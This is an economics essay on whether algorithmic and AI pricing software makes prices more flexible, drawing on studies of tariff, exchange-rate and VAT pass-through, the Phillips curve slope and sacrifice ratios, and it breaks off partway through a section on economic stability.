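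Whether pricing software will end uniform pricing depends on why chains charge the same price in every store. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, who found nearly uniform prices within American chains, suggest that it saves managers the work of setting a price for each store. Software removes most of that work, so if they are right, store-by-store pricing should spread. Cavallo puts more weight on fairness. Customers can now compare prices across locations on a phone, and they resent paying more than someone in the next town. In 2000, customers criticised Amazon for apparently charging different people different prices for the same DVDs, and the company promised never to base prices on demographics. If chains keep prices uniform mainly to avoid such anger, the practice will probably survive better software.

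Savagar and colleagues cite evidence that American retailers already adjust prices to local demand, and they expect new pricing technology to widen the range of prices that consumers face. Personalised pricing would take this furthest, because one customer's voucher can grow on the same day that another's shrinks. Price records that included those offers would show very many changes, nearly all irrelevant to inflation. National shocks could still affect prices, because a chain that prices by store or by customer can pass a rise in wholesale costs into all its prices overnight, as long as its software uses that cost as an input.

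## How fast cost shocks reach consumer prices

Software that reprices overnight may change how quickly a cost shock reaches prices but not how much of it eventually does. Short-run pass-through is the percentage change in price after a quarter or two for each one percent change in cost. Long-run pass-through is the same ratio after every seller has had time to adjust, which economists often assume takes about two years.

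Suppose the wholesale cost of kettles rises permanently by 10 percent. Wholesale costs make up half of the shop price, and shops pass on the increase pound for pound. Kettle prices eventually rise by 5 percent, so long-run pass-through is 50 percent. The table uses the Calvo model to compare a market where 10 percent of shops reprice each month with one where 30 percent do.

| Months after the shock | Slow: price rise | Slow: pass-through | Fast: price rise | Fast: pass-through |
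|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 14% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 6 | 2.3% | 23% | 4.4% | 44% |
| 12 | 3.6% | 36% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 24 | 4.6% | 46% | 5.0% | 50% |

Prices eventually reach the same level whether repricing is fast or slow. With fast repricing, kettle inflation is 4.9 percent in the first year and 0.1 percent in the second, compared with 3.6 and 1.0 percent with slow repricing. A central bank would see inflation that is higher at first but ends sooner.

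A single short-run estimate cannot distinguish fast pass-through from high long-run pass-through. Pass-through in the fast market is 44 percent after six months, but the slow market would also reach 44 percent by then if its long-run pass-through were 94 percent.

### Walmart, petrol and the dollar

Cavallo measured short-run pass-through for the Walmart products that he had looked up on Amazon. He compared the quarterly percentage change in each product's price from 2016 to 2018 with that in the national average petrol price. The regression controls for each product's average rate of price change and its price change in the previous quarter. For the exchange rate, he used the value of the dollar against the currencies of a broad group of trading partners and summed the effects over two quarters.

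Petrol price pass-through in one quarter was 28 percent for products that Amazon also sold and 19 percent for other products. Exchange-rate pass-through over two quarters was 44 percent for products that Amazon also sold and 26 percent for the rest. If the dollar fell by 10 percent, a typical product that Amazon also sold would cost 4.4 percent more after six months, and other products 2.6 percent more.

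The estimated levels are hard to take literally. If fuel accounts for 5 percent of the cost of a toaster, a 10 percent rise in petrol prices justifies a price rise of about 0.5 percent, not 2.8 percent. Every product faced the same petrol price and the same dollar exchange rate, and the data cover ten quarters at most, so the estimates probably pick up other costs that moved at the same time. The gap between the two groups of products is more credible than either level, because both groups went through the same quarters.

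Even the gap depends on the statistical method. When the data cover few quarters, including a product's previous price change distorts the standard method's estimates. Cavallo's appendix therefore adds estimates from two versions of the generalised method of moments (GMM), which economists use to correct this distortion, and from a simple regression without the product averages.

| Method | Petrol: not on Amazon | Petrol: on Amazon | Exchange rate: not on Amazon | Exchange rate: on Amazon |
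|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% | 28% | 26% | 44% |
| Simple regression | 30% | 34% | 44% | 52% |
| GMM, first version | 6% | 35% | 46% | 47% |
| GMM, second version | 6% | 23% | 66% | 69% |

The petrol gap appears with every method, but the exchange-rate gap shrinks from 18 points to between one and three when estimated with GMM. The exchange-rate gap is therefore weak evidence that online competition speeds up pass-through.

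Using price indices from many large American retailers, Cavallo also estimated that exchange-rate pass-through over two quarters rose from 12 percent in 2008–12 to 25 percent in 2013–17. This 13-point increase has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could be due to chance. Over two years, estimated pass-through rose from 4 to 44 percent, but the first figure has a standard error of 37 points, so the true value could easily have been close to 44 percent already.

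A second test compared the prices of matched products in the United States and six other countries. If the dollar loses 10 percent against the pound and pass-through is complete, the American price of a television should rise by 10 percent relative to the British one. By this measure, pass-through rose from 23 to 45 percent for food and drink and from 79 to 91 percent for electronics. The increase for food is too large to be chance, but more frequent repricing by American grocers cannot explain it, because food prices at Cavallo's American retailers lasted 6.4 months on average at both the start and the end of the decade. The size of the currency movement might explain it, since the dollar rose steeply in 2014 and 2015 and firms react sooner to large shocks. Retailers in the other countries may also have changed how they set prices.

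### Objections at Jackson Hole

Cavallo presented these results in August 2018 at Jackson Hole, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference for central bankers. According to the conference's *General Discussion*, the economist Gita Gopinath thought 44 percent was too large because the price indices covered domestic goods as well as imports, and American imports were equal to only a little over 15 percent of GDP. She suspected that the regression attributed other cost changes to the exchange rate because it included no other measure of costs.

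Cavallo agreed with her about the domestic goods and the missing controls. He replied that he aimed to show how pass-through had changed over time, and that changing the regression altered the estimated level of pass-through but not the finding that it had risen. That comparison is valid only if the missing costs distorted the estimates equally in both periods. Oil prices collapsed in 2014 while the dollar was rising, so the distortion may well have been larger in the second period.

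Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, asked whether prices responded equally to a rising and a falling dollar. Cavallo had no results on this. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, pointed out that Amazon might simply choose to sell products whose prices change often. Cavallo did not answer that point in the discussion.

Kristin Forbes, a former Bank of England policymaker, offered some support, saying that exchange-rate pass-through had risen in advanced economies. The usual view was that it had fallen around the world, but she said the fall had occurred entirely in emerging markets. Jacob Frenkel, a former governor of the Bank of Israel, argued that pass-through also depends on trust in the central bank, because firms that expect it to keep inflation low are slower to raise prices when the currency falls.

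### The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026

Tariffs give a cleaner test than exchange rates because they raise the cost of only some products, on known dates. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez (2025), in *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs*, followed the daily prices of 359,104 products at five large American retailers from October 2024 to October 2025. They used AI models to identify the origin of many of the products and the tariff that applied to them.

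Prices began to rise within a week of the tariff announcement of 4 March 2025. Affected products were about 1 percent more expensive than unaffected ones after ten days, 1.5 percent after 25 days and 2 percent after two to three months. Most shops were still selling stock imported before the tariffs, so the first increases came in anticipation of higher costs.

After seven months, pass-through was 24 percent of the tariffs importers actually paid, about half the possible maximum. Import costs make up roughly half of the retail price, and the rest goes to shops and distributors, so a 23.8 percent tariff would raise prices by about 11.9 percent if sellers passed it on in full. Prices rose by about 5.1 percent.

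If long-run pass-through is 50 percent, a rough calculation with the Calvo model shows that retailers needed to change about 9 percent of prices a month to reach 24 percent pass-through in seven months. That is close to the American average, excluding sales, before algorithms spread. Cavallo found that large retailers changed about 16 percent of prices a month in 2014–17, excluding transport. At that rate, pass-through should have reached about 35 percent. Retailers therefore passed on the tariffs more slowly than their usual rate of price changes implies, although they may have been waiting to sell old stock or expecting the tariffs to end.

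In the American trade war of 2018–19, by contrast, less than 5 percent of the tariff had reached retail prices after a year. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez attribute the faster response in 2025 to larger and broader tariffs and to more flexible pricing since the pandemic. They did not identify which products were priced by algorithms, so the comparison cannot show that algorithms contributed.

The earlier figure may also be too low. In an abstract reprinted in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026), Liang Bai and co-authors report that tariffs on Chinese goods raised the prices of products with an unchanged barcode by only 14 percent of the tariff, while the price per unit of weight rose by 44 percent of the tariff. They attribute the difference to product replacement. A firm that replaces a 500-gram pack with a 400-gram pack at the same price has raised the price per gram by 25 percent,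 but a program that tracks identical products would record no increase. Scraped data and any study that looks only at repricing can miss this form of pass-through.

Repricing by shops is also only the last step. *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) estimates that a 10 percent tariff on all imports raises the prices of consumer goods other than oil products by 2.6 percent within a year. About 1.7 points come directly from imported goods, whose prices at the border rise almost fully in the first month. The other 0.9 points come from American producers, which pay more for imported parts and face less foreign competition, and take nine to twelve months to reach consumers. Better software in shops would do little to shorten that delay, because shops cannot pass on a cost increase before their suppliers charge them for it.

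### Large shocks

Large shocks reach consumers faster than small ones, with or without algorithms. Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara (2024), in *Large Shocks Travel Fast*, found that firms changed prices much more often after the energy shock of 2022. In their state-dependent model, fitted to data from before the shock, a large rise in costs leads firms to reprice much more often and pass the increase on quickly, which the Calvo model does not predict.

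In the euro area, 8.2 percent of prices changed each month before 2020. At that rate, 40 percent of firms have repriced six months after a shock. At the 2022 rate of 12 percent, 54 percent have. The true effect is probably larger, because firms with the most outdated prices tend to reprice first. Inflation can add to it by leading firms to reprice more often, a feedback called the inflation accelerator.

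The American tariffs fit the same pattern, with pass-through of 24 percent for tariff increases above 15 percent and 15 percent for smaller ones. Because recent shocks have been unusually large, it is hard to attribute the fast pass-through of recent years to algorithms. Software should make the most difference to small cost changes, which a manager would otherwise ignore for months. Of the studies here, only Cavallo's Walmart regressions cover a period without a large shock, and they are the least reliable.

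### When costs fall

Canada provides a good test of price falls because it put a 25 percent tariff on many American products on 4 March 2025, then lifted most of its retaliatory tariffs on 1 September. *The Price Impact of Canadian Retaliatory Tariffs* (Cavallo, Kryvtsov and colleagues, 2026) compares the daily prices of tariffed products at large Canadian retailers with those of Canadian goods in categories without tariffs.

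The gap between the two peaked after 105 days at 6 percent, about a quarter of the tariff. By the end of December it had fallen to 1.2 percent, mostly in the first three months. Prices therefore fell about as fast as they had risen. In both directions, retailers adjusted mainly by changing more prices rather than making bigger changes.

Differences between retailers explained 41 percent of the measured tariff effect, differences between product categories 30 percent, and a common response the remaining 29 percent. Grocers reversed their price increases within about a month, and appliance and electronics retailers within about three months, but a household goods retailer still had at least half of its increase in place at the end of the year. Differences in pricing software could produce this pattern, but so could differences in stock, and the study does not record which retailers used algorithms.

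Most of the delay seems to have come from retailers' decisions rather than from limits on how quickly they could change prices. The appliance retailer waited a month to reprice, then did so within two days. Its tariffed products were 0.4 percent cheaper than the comparison goods on 1 April and 7 percent more expensive on 3 April. Canada's tariffs on those products had not changed, but the United States had announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April, which probably persuaded the retailer that the trade conflict would last.

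The Bank of Canada asked 205 firms how much of a tariff they would pass on to customers. Firms told to assume that the tariff would last one year said 59 percent on average, and those told three years said 80 percent. Cavallo, Kryvtsov and colleagues show that a Calvo model in which 10 percent of prices change each month predicts a gap of this size, because a firm that may be stuck with its new price for a year has to consider what happens after the tariff ends. If 30 percent of prices change each month, the gap almost disappears. Fast repricing can therefore increase pass-through as well as speed it up when a shock is temporary.

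Two of the retailers put a "Tariff" label on some of the affected products. Prices of labelled products rose by about 10 percent at the peak, while those of unlabelled ones showed no clear increase. For brands sold both in shops that used the labels and in shops that didn't, prices rose by about 12 percent in the shops with labels and hardly at all in the others. The retailers may have labelled products whose prices they already planned to raise, but the result fits the idea that customers accept an increase more readily when they can see its cause.

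Spain cut value added tax (VAT), a sales tax included in the shelf price, on basic foods from 1 January 2023, five days after announcing the change. Forteza, Prades and Roca (2025), in *Analyzing VAT pass-through in Spain using web-scraped supermarket data and machine learning*, tracked about 21,000 products at one supermarket and compared foods covered by the cut, such as milk, with similar foods that were not, such as yoghurt. The supermarket passed on about 80 percent of the cut within a week and 90 percent within two. When the tax on olive oil fell again in July 2024, the supermarket passed on the full cut in two days. When the government partly reversed the cuts that October, about 70 percent of the increase reached prices in two weeks, so the tax cuts passed through somewhat faster than the rise.

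Results for other VAT changes are broadly similar. Forteza and colleagues cite research that found about 70 percent pass-through of Germany's temporary cut in 2020, and full pass-through in both directions in Portugal in 2023 and 2024. They also show that measuring the speed of pass-through requires daily data. In one comparison, estimated pass-through a week after the Spanish cut was 87.5 percent using daily prices and 62.5 percent using weekly averages. With quarterly Walmart data, Cavallo could not have distinguished a two-day response from a two-month one.

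Ordinary cost cuts probably reach consumers more slowly than a VAT cut or the removal of Canada's tariffs. A VAT cut is public and applies to every competitor on the same day, and politicians monitor shop prices afterwards. Canadian shoppers also knew that the tariffs had been removed. When a wholesaler lowers the price of kettles, nobody outside the trade notices, so a shop can keep the saving until a rival undercuts it. Cavallo, Kryvtsov and colleagues cite older research in which prices tended to respond faster or more fully to cost increases than to decreases.

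The United States has not yet had a clean tariff removal to compare with Canada's. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind most of the broad tariffs did not authorise them, and the government replaced them with a temporary 10 percent surcharge. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Goldman Sachs economists thought prices were unlikely to fall much soon. New tariffs on more than 80 countries took effect in late July, according to ABC News' *What Trump's sweeping new tariffs mean for your wallet* (2026), so retailers had little reason to expect lower costs to last.

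Programs that match the cheapest rival should speed up price falls more than rises. If one shop passes on a cost saving, the others match it within the hour, but after a cost increase they raise prices only when the cheapest shop does or when their own price floors take effect. Testing this would require data on how each seller sets its prices, which the tariff, VAT and energy studies lack.

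## The Phillips curve and the real effects of interest-rate changes

A rise in interest rates affects prices less directly than a tariff does, because it must first reduce spending and then firms' costs. The slope of the Phillips curve measures how strongly inflation responds to these changes. Software that leads firms to change prices more often should steepen the curve, and the standard model includes a formula for how much.

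### The slope formula

Economists derive the New Keynesian Phillips curve from the Calvo model:

*π*ₜ = *β* × E*π*ₜ₊₁ + *λ* × *m*ₜ, where *λ* = (1 − *θ*)(1 − *βθ*) / *θ*

- *π*ₜ is inflation in this quarter, and E*π*ₜ₊₁ is the inflation that firms now expect in the next one.
- *β* is the discount factor, the value today of a pound of profit next quarter. A *β* of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 4 percent a year.
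- *θ* is the share of prices that firms leave unchanged in a quarter.
- *m*ₜ is real marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit relative to the general price level, as a percentage deviation from normal.

Central banks usually think in terms of slack rather than marginal cost, so they need the slope of inflation against the output gap, which is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. If a gap of 1 percent raises real marginal cost by *η* percent, this slope is *κ* = *λ* × *η*. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026), a survey of attempts to estimate *κ*, describes it as the number that determines how much output is lost when inflation is brought down.

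The large American retailers that Cavallo studied changed 15.4 percent of their regular prices each month in 2008–10. At that rate 60.5 percent of prices last a whole quarter (0.846 cubed), so *θ* is 0.605 and *λ* is about 0.26. If real marginal cost rises 1 percent above normal for one quarter only, the 39.5 percent of firms that reprice (1 − *θ*) know that their new prices will probably outlast the rise in costs. They therefore aim for prices only 0.40 percent (1 − *βθ*) above the general price level. Because the price level itself rises by 0.26 percent that quarter, they have to raise their prices by 0.66 percent. Multiplying 0.66 by 39.5 percent gives inflation of 0.26 percent. Dividing by *θ* in the formula for *λ* accounts for the extra increase firms need because the price level is rising.

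By 2014–17 the retailers were changing 27.4 percent of prices a month. That lowers *θ* to 0.383, so 62 percent of firms reprice each quarter. Each repricing firm also puts more weight on today's cost, 0.62, because it expects to change its price again soon. The slope term *λ* rises to about 1.00, nearly four times its earlier value, although the frequency of price changes less than doubled.

Central banks should expect a smaller change, because these retailers sell only part of what people buy. If the frequency of price changes followed their path for a quarter of spending and stayed at 10 percent a month for the rest, the average would rise from 11.35 to 14.35 percent. In the formula, this would raise *λ* from about 0.135 to 0.224, an increase of two thirds.

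### Why the average overstates flexibility

Even that increase is too large, because the fastest sellers raise the average frequency of price changes. After a shock, hotels finish adjusting their prices within weeks, when barbers have hardly started. The average frequency therefore gives the right speed of adjustment in the first month but overstates it in every later month.

In the example, an economy where every firm changed 14.35 percent of its prices a month would have 16 percent of prices still to adjust after a year. In the mixed economy the share is 22 percent, and nearly all of those prices belong to the slow three quarters of the economy. The share was 25 percent before the retailers sped up, so their faster repricing made little difference to the prices that take longest to adjust.

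*Heterogeneity in Price Setting and the Real Effects of Monetary Shocks* (Carvalho, 2005) calculated the size of this error. When a change in total spending is permanent and firms ignore rivals' prices, the total effect on output is proportional to the average duration of prices across firms. The duration computed from the average frequency of price changes is always shorter. In the American price data, the average duration was 6.6 months, but the average frequency implied only 3.8 months. A model built on the average frequency would therefore miss more than 40 percent of the effect on output. The gap was wider in the euro area, where the average duration was 13 to 15 months and the average frequency implied 6.6.

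In the mixed economy, the average duration falls from 8.6 to 7.9 months when the retailers speed up. In an economy of identical firms with those durations, *λ* rises from 0.125 to 0.149, an increase of about a fifth instead of two thirds.

Strategic complementarity further widens the gap between mixed economies and economies of identical firms, because fast firms limit their price changes to stay close to slow firms' prices. Carvalho found that an economy of identical firms would need an average price duration of 5 to 11 quarters, depending on the model and the shock, to behave like a realistic mixed one, although the average price in the data lasted only 2.2 quarters. Software will therefore change the Phillips curve less if it speeds up sellers that already adjust prices often than if it speeds up slow ones such as barbers, landlords and insurers.

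### The sacrifice ratio and the power to create jobs

A steeper curve lowers the sacrifice ratio, which is the output lost for each percentage point of lower inflation. To calculate it, suppose that firms expect next quarter's inflation to equal last quarter's, that *β* is close enough to 1 to ignore, and that *η* is 0.2, so that a 1 percent fall in output lowers real marginal cost by 0.2 percent. Lowering annual inflation by one point means lowering quarterly inflation by 0.25 points, which requires a total output gap, summed over quarters, of 0.25 divided by *κ*.

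| Who reprices faster | *λ* before | *λ* after | Sacrifice ratio before | Sacrifice ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.2% of a year's output | 0.3% |
| A quarter of spending, using average frequency | 0.135 | 0.224 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| A quarter of spending, using average duration | 0.125 | 0.149 | 2.5% | 2.1% |

The value of *η* is a guess, and a different one would change every sacrifice ratio in the table by the same proportion. The last row is the most realistic, but even it assumes that the average frequency rises by three percentage points, while algorithms have probably added only one to two points since 2008.

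The assumption about expectations matters more than *η*. If everyone believes a central bank that promises lower inflation, firms set lower prices at their next opportunity and inflation falls with almost no loss of output. Carvalho shows that in the Calvo model a permanent, fully understood fall in the growth of spending has no cumulative effect on output, however sticky prices are. In practice, disinflations reduce employment partly because people do not believe such promises straight away, and pricing software has no obvious effect on how quickly they do.

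Software could help more if the problem is outdated information. In another group of models in Carvalho's paper, firms can change their prices at any time but rarely update the information behind them. The output lost after a lasting fall in spending growth is proportional to the square of the delay between updates, so halving every firm's delay would cut the loss to a quarter. A program that processes new sales data every night could shorten these delays if managers also let it revise their pricing plans.

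When prices change more often, reducing inflation takes a smaller loss of output, but interest-rate cuts also create fewer jobs. If a rate cut permanently raises total spending by 1 percent, the extra output totals 0.72 percent of a year's output when prices last 8.6 months on average, and 0.66 percent when they last 7.9 months. The rest of the extra spending goes into higher prices. A central bank facing a recession with inflation on target would therefore have to cut rates further to bring back the same number of jobs.

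### Industry prices after an interest-rate surprise

In the most direct test so far, San Francisco Fed economists examined whether prices fall further after a rate rise in industries that use more AI pricing. Because the Federal Reserve raises rates when it expects inflation, comparing prices before and after each rise would mix up cause and effect. The economists instead used monetary policy surprises, which are movements in financial markets within a narrow window around each Fed announcement that show what investors had not expected. They then removed the part of each movement that earlier economic and financial data could have predicted.

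For each quarter from 2010 to 2019, they combined the surprises with official industry price indices and each industry's AI share of pricing jobs, measured from job advertisements. They then estimated how far each industry's prices moved over periods of up to 12 quarters after a surprise.

Two years after a surprise interest-rate increase of one percentage point, prices had fallen by an extra 0.17 percent in an industry whose AI pricing share was one standard deviation (1.7 percentage points) above average. The gap was largest after about ten quarters. It was statistically significant, but the San Francisco Fed's economists call it economically small and point out that AI pricing was still rare in those years.

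A surprise of one percentage point is also far outside their data. Adams and colleagues used the same series of surprises for the same decade, and the largest unexpected tightening at a single announcement raised the one-year interest rate by about 0.07 percentage points. A surprise of that size would lower prices in the high-AI industry by roughly an extra 0.01 percent. Estimates for larger surprises assume that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the surprise.

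The timing fits faster repricing only loosely. If AI pricing only made firms reprice sooner, the gap should open early and close as other industries catch up. In the Calvo model, the gap between an industry that changes 12 percent of its prices a month and one that changes 10 percent is widest about nine months after a shock, and more than two thirds of it has closed after 30 months. Interest rates take time to affect spending, which would delay the peak. But a gap that is still near its widest after 30 months fits at least as well with an industry whose customers cut back more or whose profit margins shrink more.

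### What job postings can identify

Job postings show which industries wanted to hire people with AI and pricing skills, but not how often firms changed prices. Adams and colleagues leave the effect of AI pricing on the frequency and size of price changes to future research.

The postings measure misses firms that use algorithms without advertising for AI staff. This blurs the difference between high and low adopters and pulls the estimate towards zero, so the true effect of algorithmic pricing in general could be larger than 0.17 percent.

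Other errors could create an apparent effect where none exists. Industries that advertise many AI pricing jobs may differ from the rest in many ways besides their use of software. Their customers may react differently to interest rates, and their firms may have changed prices at different speeds long before AI. Hong, Klepacz and colleagues (2021), in *The Real Effects of Monetary Shocks*, found that features unrelated to price changes also helped to predict how strongly monetary shocks affect output, so leaving them out of a comparison across industries can mislead.

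A cleaner test would follow firms that began using pricing software at different dates and compare their prices before and after, as researchers have done with electronic shelf labels. The San Francisco Fed study had no prices for individual firms, and its job data came from publicly traded companies while its price indices covered whole industries. The standard deviation of 1.7 points was probably larger than the national AI share of pricing jobs in any year of the sample, so a few industries with unusually high shares must account for much of the result.

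The evidence is no stronger for the sellers most able to reprice. The study of online prices in 2010–12 found no response to monetary news.

### Share prices of firms that use AI pricing

Adams and colleagues found a clearer difference in the stock market. They compared the same-day returns of firms with different AI shares of pricing jobs across 81 Fed announcements between January 2010 and December 2019. A surprise that lowered the one-year interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point raised share prices by about 2.5 to 3 percent on average. For a firm with an AI pricing share of 15 percent, about Amazon's level, the rise was nearly one percentage point larger. For the average firm in the sample, with a share of 0.44 percent, it was about 0.03 points larger.

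The result held after controlling for how often firms in the same industry changed prices, and after allowing firm size, productivity and other characteristics to affect the reaction. It came entirely from firms close to consumers, and only from surprise tightening. At Amazon's level of AI pricing, a surprise increase of a quarter of a point lowered the share price by about 1.7 extra percentage points, while surprise cuts made no reliable difference. A Kansas City Fed bulletin in January 2026 suggested that firms with AI pricing may be more responsive to both tightening and easing, but the stock data support this only for tightening.

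This does not necessarily confirm that AI pricing makes prices more flexible, because flexible prices should usually protect a firm's profits. The shop in the earlier example sells 200 − 5*p* kettles a week at a price of *p* pounds, pays £20 for each one and earns £500 a week by charging £30. If higher interest rates reduce its sales at any price by 10 kettles a week, its profit falls to £400 if it still charges £30, or £405 if it cuts the price to the new best level, £29. A shop that can change its price loses slightly less, so its shares should fall slightly less too. Adams and colleagues cite earlier work by Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber, who found that share prices of firms with more flexible prices were less volatile after monetary news. Their own regressions do not fit that pattern well, because firms in industries that changed prices more often gained more from surprise interest-rate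 cuts.

There are two plausible ways to reconcile the evidence. The first is that repricing helps a single shop but can hurt a whole industry. If every seller's program cuts prices within a day of a fall in demand, none wins customers from the others and all earn less. The second, from Adams and colleagues, is that firms with AI pricing have higher profit margins, partly because they are better at charging more to customers who will pay more, and weak demand leaves less of that extra profit to collect. In their model, firms can set every price freely, and a change in demand still affects profits most at the firms that use AI pricing most.

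The second explanation accounts for the stock-market result without a change in price stickiness, so the result is weak evidence about the Phillips curve. But it does suggest that higher interest rates may reduce the profits of firms like Amazon by more than investors would expect from how often these firms change prices.

### Digitalisation and the slope in Europe

Ari, Garcia-Macia and Mishra (2023), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Has the Phillips Curve Become Steeper?*, estimated the slope of the Phillips curve using quarterly data for 17 sectors in 24 European economies from 2012 to 2019. They related each sector's inflation to its own output gap and tested whether the relation was stronger where more firms sold online. A firm counted as selling online if e-commerce made up at least 1 percent of its turnover.

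It was stronger where the share of such firms was higher, with a slope about 0.027 higher for every ten percentage points. The estimate changed little when the researchers kept only countries that use the euro or tie their currency to it. Those countries share one interest rate, so the result does not come from central banks reacting differently to different economies. Sectors that traded more with other countries had flatter curves.

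In the paper's estimates, output 1 percent above normal raised annual inflation by less than 0.04 percentage points in every economy for which an average was calculated. Changes in online selling and trade since the pandemic altered this effect by only 0.01 to 0.02 points. The curve became slightly steeper in Britain, Spain, Italy and the euro area as a whole, and slightly flatter in France and Germany, where the measure of online selling had fallen. Ari and colleagues conclude that these changes in slope are not economically significant, and they are right that a steeper curve cannot explain the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

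The conclusion is less obvious for the sacrifice ratio, which depends on the proportional change in the slope. A rise from 0.03 to 0.045 cuts the output cost of a disinflation by a third, even though both curves look flat on a chart. But at either slope, lowering inflation by several points through weaker demand alone would take an enormous recession. Without one, most of the fall would have to come from lower expected inflation or easing supply problems, as it probably did after 2022, so the slope would matter little.

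Ari and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in British price records from 2008 to mid-2021. They estimated that a price lasted 8.2 months on average in a sector with little online selling (the 25th percentile) and 4.5 months in one with a lot (the 75th). The records cover only physical shops and count temporary discounts as price changes. Shops both raised and cut prices more often where online selling was higher, so discounting alone does not explain the result. The result conflicts with the euro-area study of 135 million price quotes, which found no important link between online shopping and how often prices changed. That study controlled for more of the other differences between products, and it measured whether people buy a kind of product online rather than how many firms sell that way.

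The IMF slopes are limited evidence about consumers because most of the 17 sectors, which produced about 42 percent of output in these economies, are in manufacturing. Selling online is also a loose proxy for algorithmic pricing, since a furniture maker can take orders on its website and still change its prices only once a year. The paper cites more direct evidence on output from Christian Glocker and Philipp Piribauer, who found that monetary policy shocks affected output less when online shops had a larger share of retail trade.

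### Why central banks see so little

Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said in September 2024 that digitally intensive firms change prices more often, so the Phillips curve "might be steeper than previously thought" (MNI, *Macklem Sees AI Offering Near-Term Inflationary Pressures*, 2024). Lombardelli and Patel accept the theory but see little sign of it in the data so far.

The two positions are compatible, because a modest change in the slope would be very hard to see. If a central bank always raised rates enough to offset any boom before it affected inflation, a chart of inflation against slack would be flat whether firms repriced daily or once a year. The remaining variation would come mostly from supply shocks, which raise inflation while output falls and so make the curve appear to slope the wrong way. Vansteenberghe explains that the estimated slope flattens as the central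 bank gets better at its job.

Even careful statistical methods leave a wide range of estimates. Vansteenberghe cites work by Frank Kleibergen and Sophocles Mavroeidis, whose confidence interval for the degree of price stickiness in the American Phillips curve had no upper limit, so their data could not rule out prices that almost never change. With that much uncertainty, nobody could detect a rise in *λ* from 0.125 to 0.149. More credible recent methods compare regions within a country, which avoids the problem of the central bank reacting to national economic conditions. But these methods estimate a regional slope, and economists need a full model to turn it into a national one.

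Inflation varied more in the pandemic years, but the steep Phillips curve that appeared after 2020 has two possible explanations. *The Bones and Shapes of the Phillips Curve* (2025) distinguishes a lasting change in how prices are set from a curve that was always bent and becomes steep when workers and goods are scarce. The two have different implications for 2027 because only a bent curve flattens again as shortages ease. By 2024 the frequency of price changes had returned close to its old level, which favours the bent curve.

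The lack of evidence from aggregate data is therefore a weak reason to think that nothing has changed, but a better reason to doubt a large change. If *λ* had quadrupled across the whole economy, inflation would probably have fallen sharply whenever unemployment rose, and central banks would have noticed.

### The sticky-wage objection

The economist Scott Sumner raised a more basic objection on the website Econlib in August 2018, in response to reports of Cavallo's Jackson Hole paper. He argued that macroeconomics went wrong by building its models around sticky prices. In his view, monetary policy affects jobs because wages are sticky. If spending across the economy falls and wages do not, firms cannot afford as many workers, even if every price is perfectly flexible.

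For example, a cabinet maker sells each cabinet for £1,000 and spends £600 on wages and £300 on timber to make it. Spending in the economy falls by 6 percent, and so does the price of timber, which trades like a commodity. The cabinet maker's pricing software reacts the same day, but wages stay fixed until the next pay round, so the cost of a cabinet falls by only 2 percent, to £882. Keeping the same percentage margin over cost lowers the price to £980. With 6 percent less to spend and prices only 2 percent lower, customers buy about 4 percent fewer cabinets. If wages were as flexible as timber prices, the price would have fallen to £940 and sales would not have changed.

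A reader objected in the comments that if wages are stuck, firms will mostly respond to weak demand by producing less instead of cutting prices, which hardly counts as fully flexible pricing. Sumner answered that "prices" does not normally include wages, and that there was little or no evidence of wages becoming more flexible even as prices did.

Both arguments are reasonable, and both fit the Phillips curve formula. Sticky wages keep *η* small because firms' costs barely fall when output does. They also make *η* smaller as firms reprice faster. Real marginal cost is cost relative to price, so when a firm cuts its price and its wages stay the same, its real cost rises and it has less reason to cut again. The sacrifice ratios in the table are calculated with *η* fixed at 0.2. If wages stay as sticky as they are now, the table overstates how far faster repricing would reduce the sacrifice ratio.

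The reply to Sumner is that sticky prices still matter when wages are sticky. Without any repricing, the cabinet maker would have sold 6 percent fewer cabinets, so the software prevented about a third of the loss even though wages did not move. The share of the loss prevented is smaller when labour makes up more of a firm's costs, so it would be small for a barber and larger for an electronics shop whose main cost is imported stock. For a grocer it depends on suppliers, because the wholesale price of bread includes the wages of bakers and drivers, which usually change once a year.

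## Whether more flexible prices make the economy more or less stable

With pricing software, the cabinet maker lost about a third fewer sales than it would have with fixed prices. If software did the same for every firm, recessions would be milder, provided customers still wanted to borrow and spend. In a long slump, falling prices can discourage both. Whether flexible prices make an economy more stable depends largely on how strongly its central bank reacts to inflation.

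### Three kinds of volatility

Individual prices, monthly inflation and output can each be volatile while the other two are stable. Hotel rates may change every day, but their average hardly moves if hotels raise and cut them on different days. Inflation becomes volatile only when many prices move in the same direction at once. Even then, output can stay steady, because prices may absorb shocks that would otherwise have changed how much firms sell.

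Products whose prices change often have more volatile inflation. In the Boston Fed's *Transitory or Persistent?* (2025), Cotton and Garga divided American consumer prices other than rents into a flexible half and a sticky half. From 1998 to 2019, prices in both halves rose by an average of 0.16 percent a month. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, was 0.8 percentage points for flexible prices and 0.1 points for sticky ones.

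In data from before 2020, an unexpected rise in flexible prices faded within two months and barely affected sticky prices. When Cotton and Garga added data from 2020 to early 2025, they found that such a rise lasted longer and spread faster. By the end of 2024, their estimates had begun to move back towards the earlier pattern.

### How flexible prices steady output

When total spending falls, firms lose fewer sales if prices fall with it. Bhattarai, Eggertsson and Schoenle (2014) show in *Is Increased Price Flexibility Stabilizing? Redux* that more flexible prices always reduce swings in output when total spending does not depend on what firms charge.

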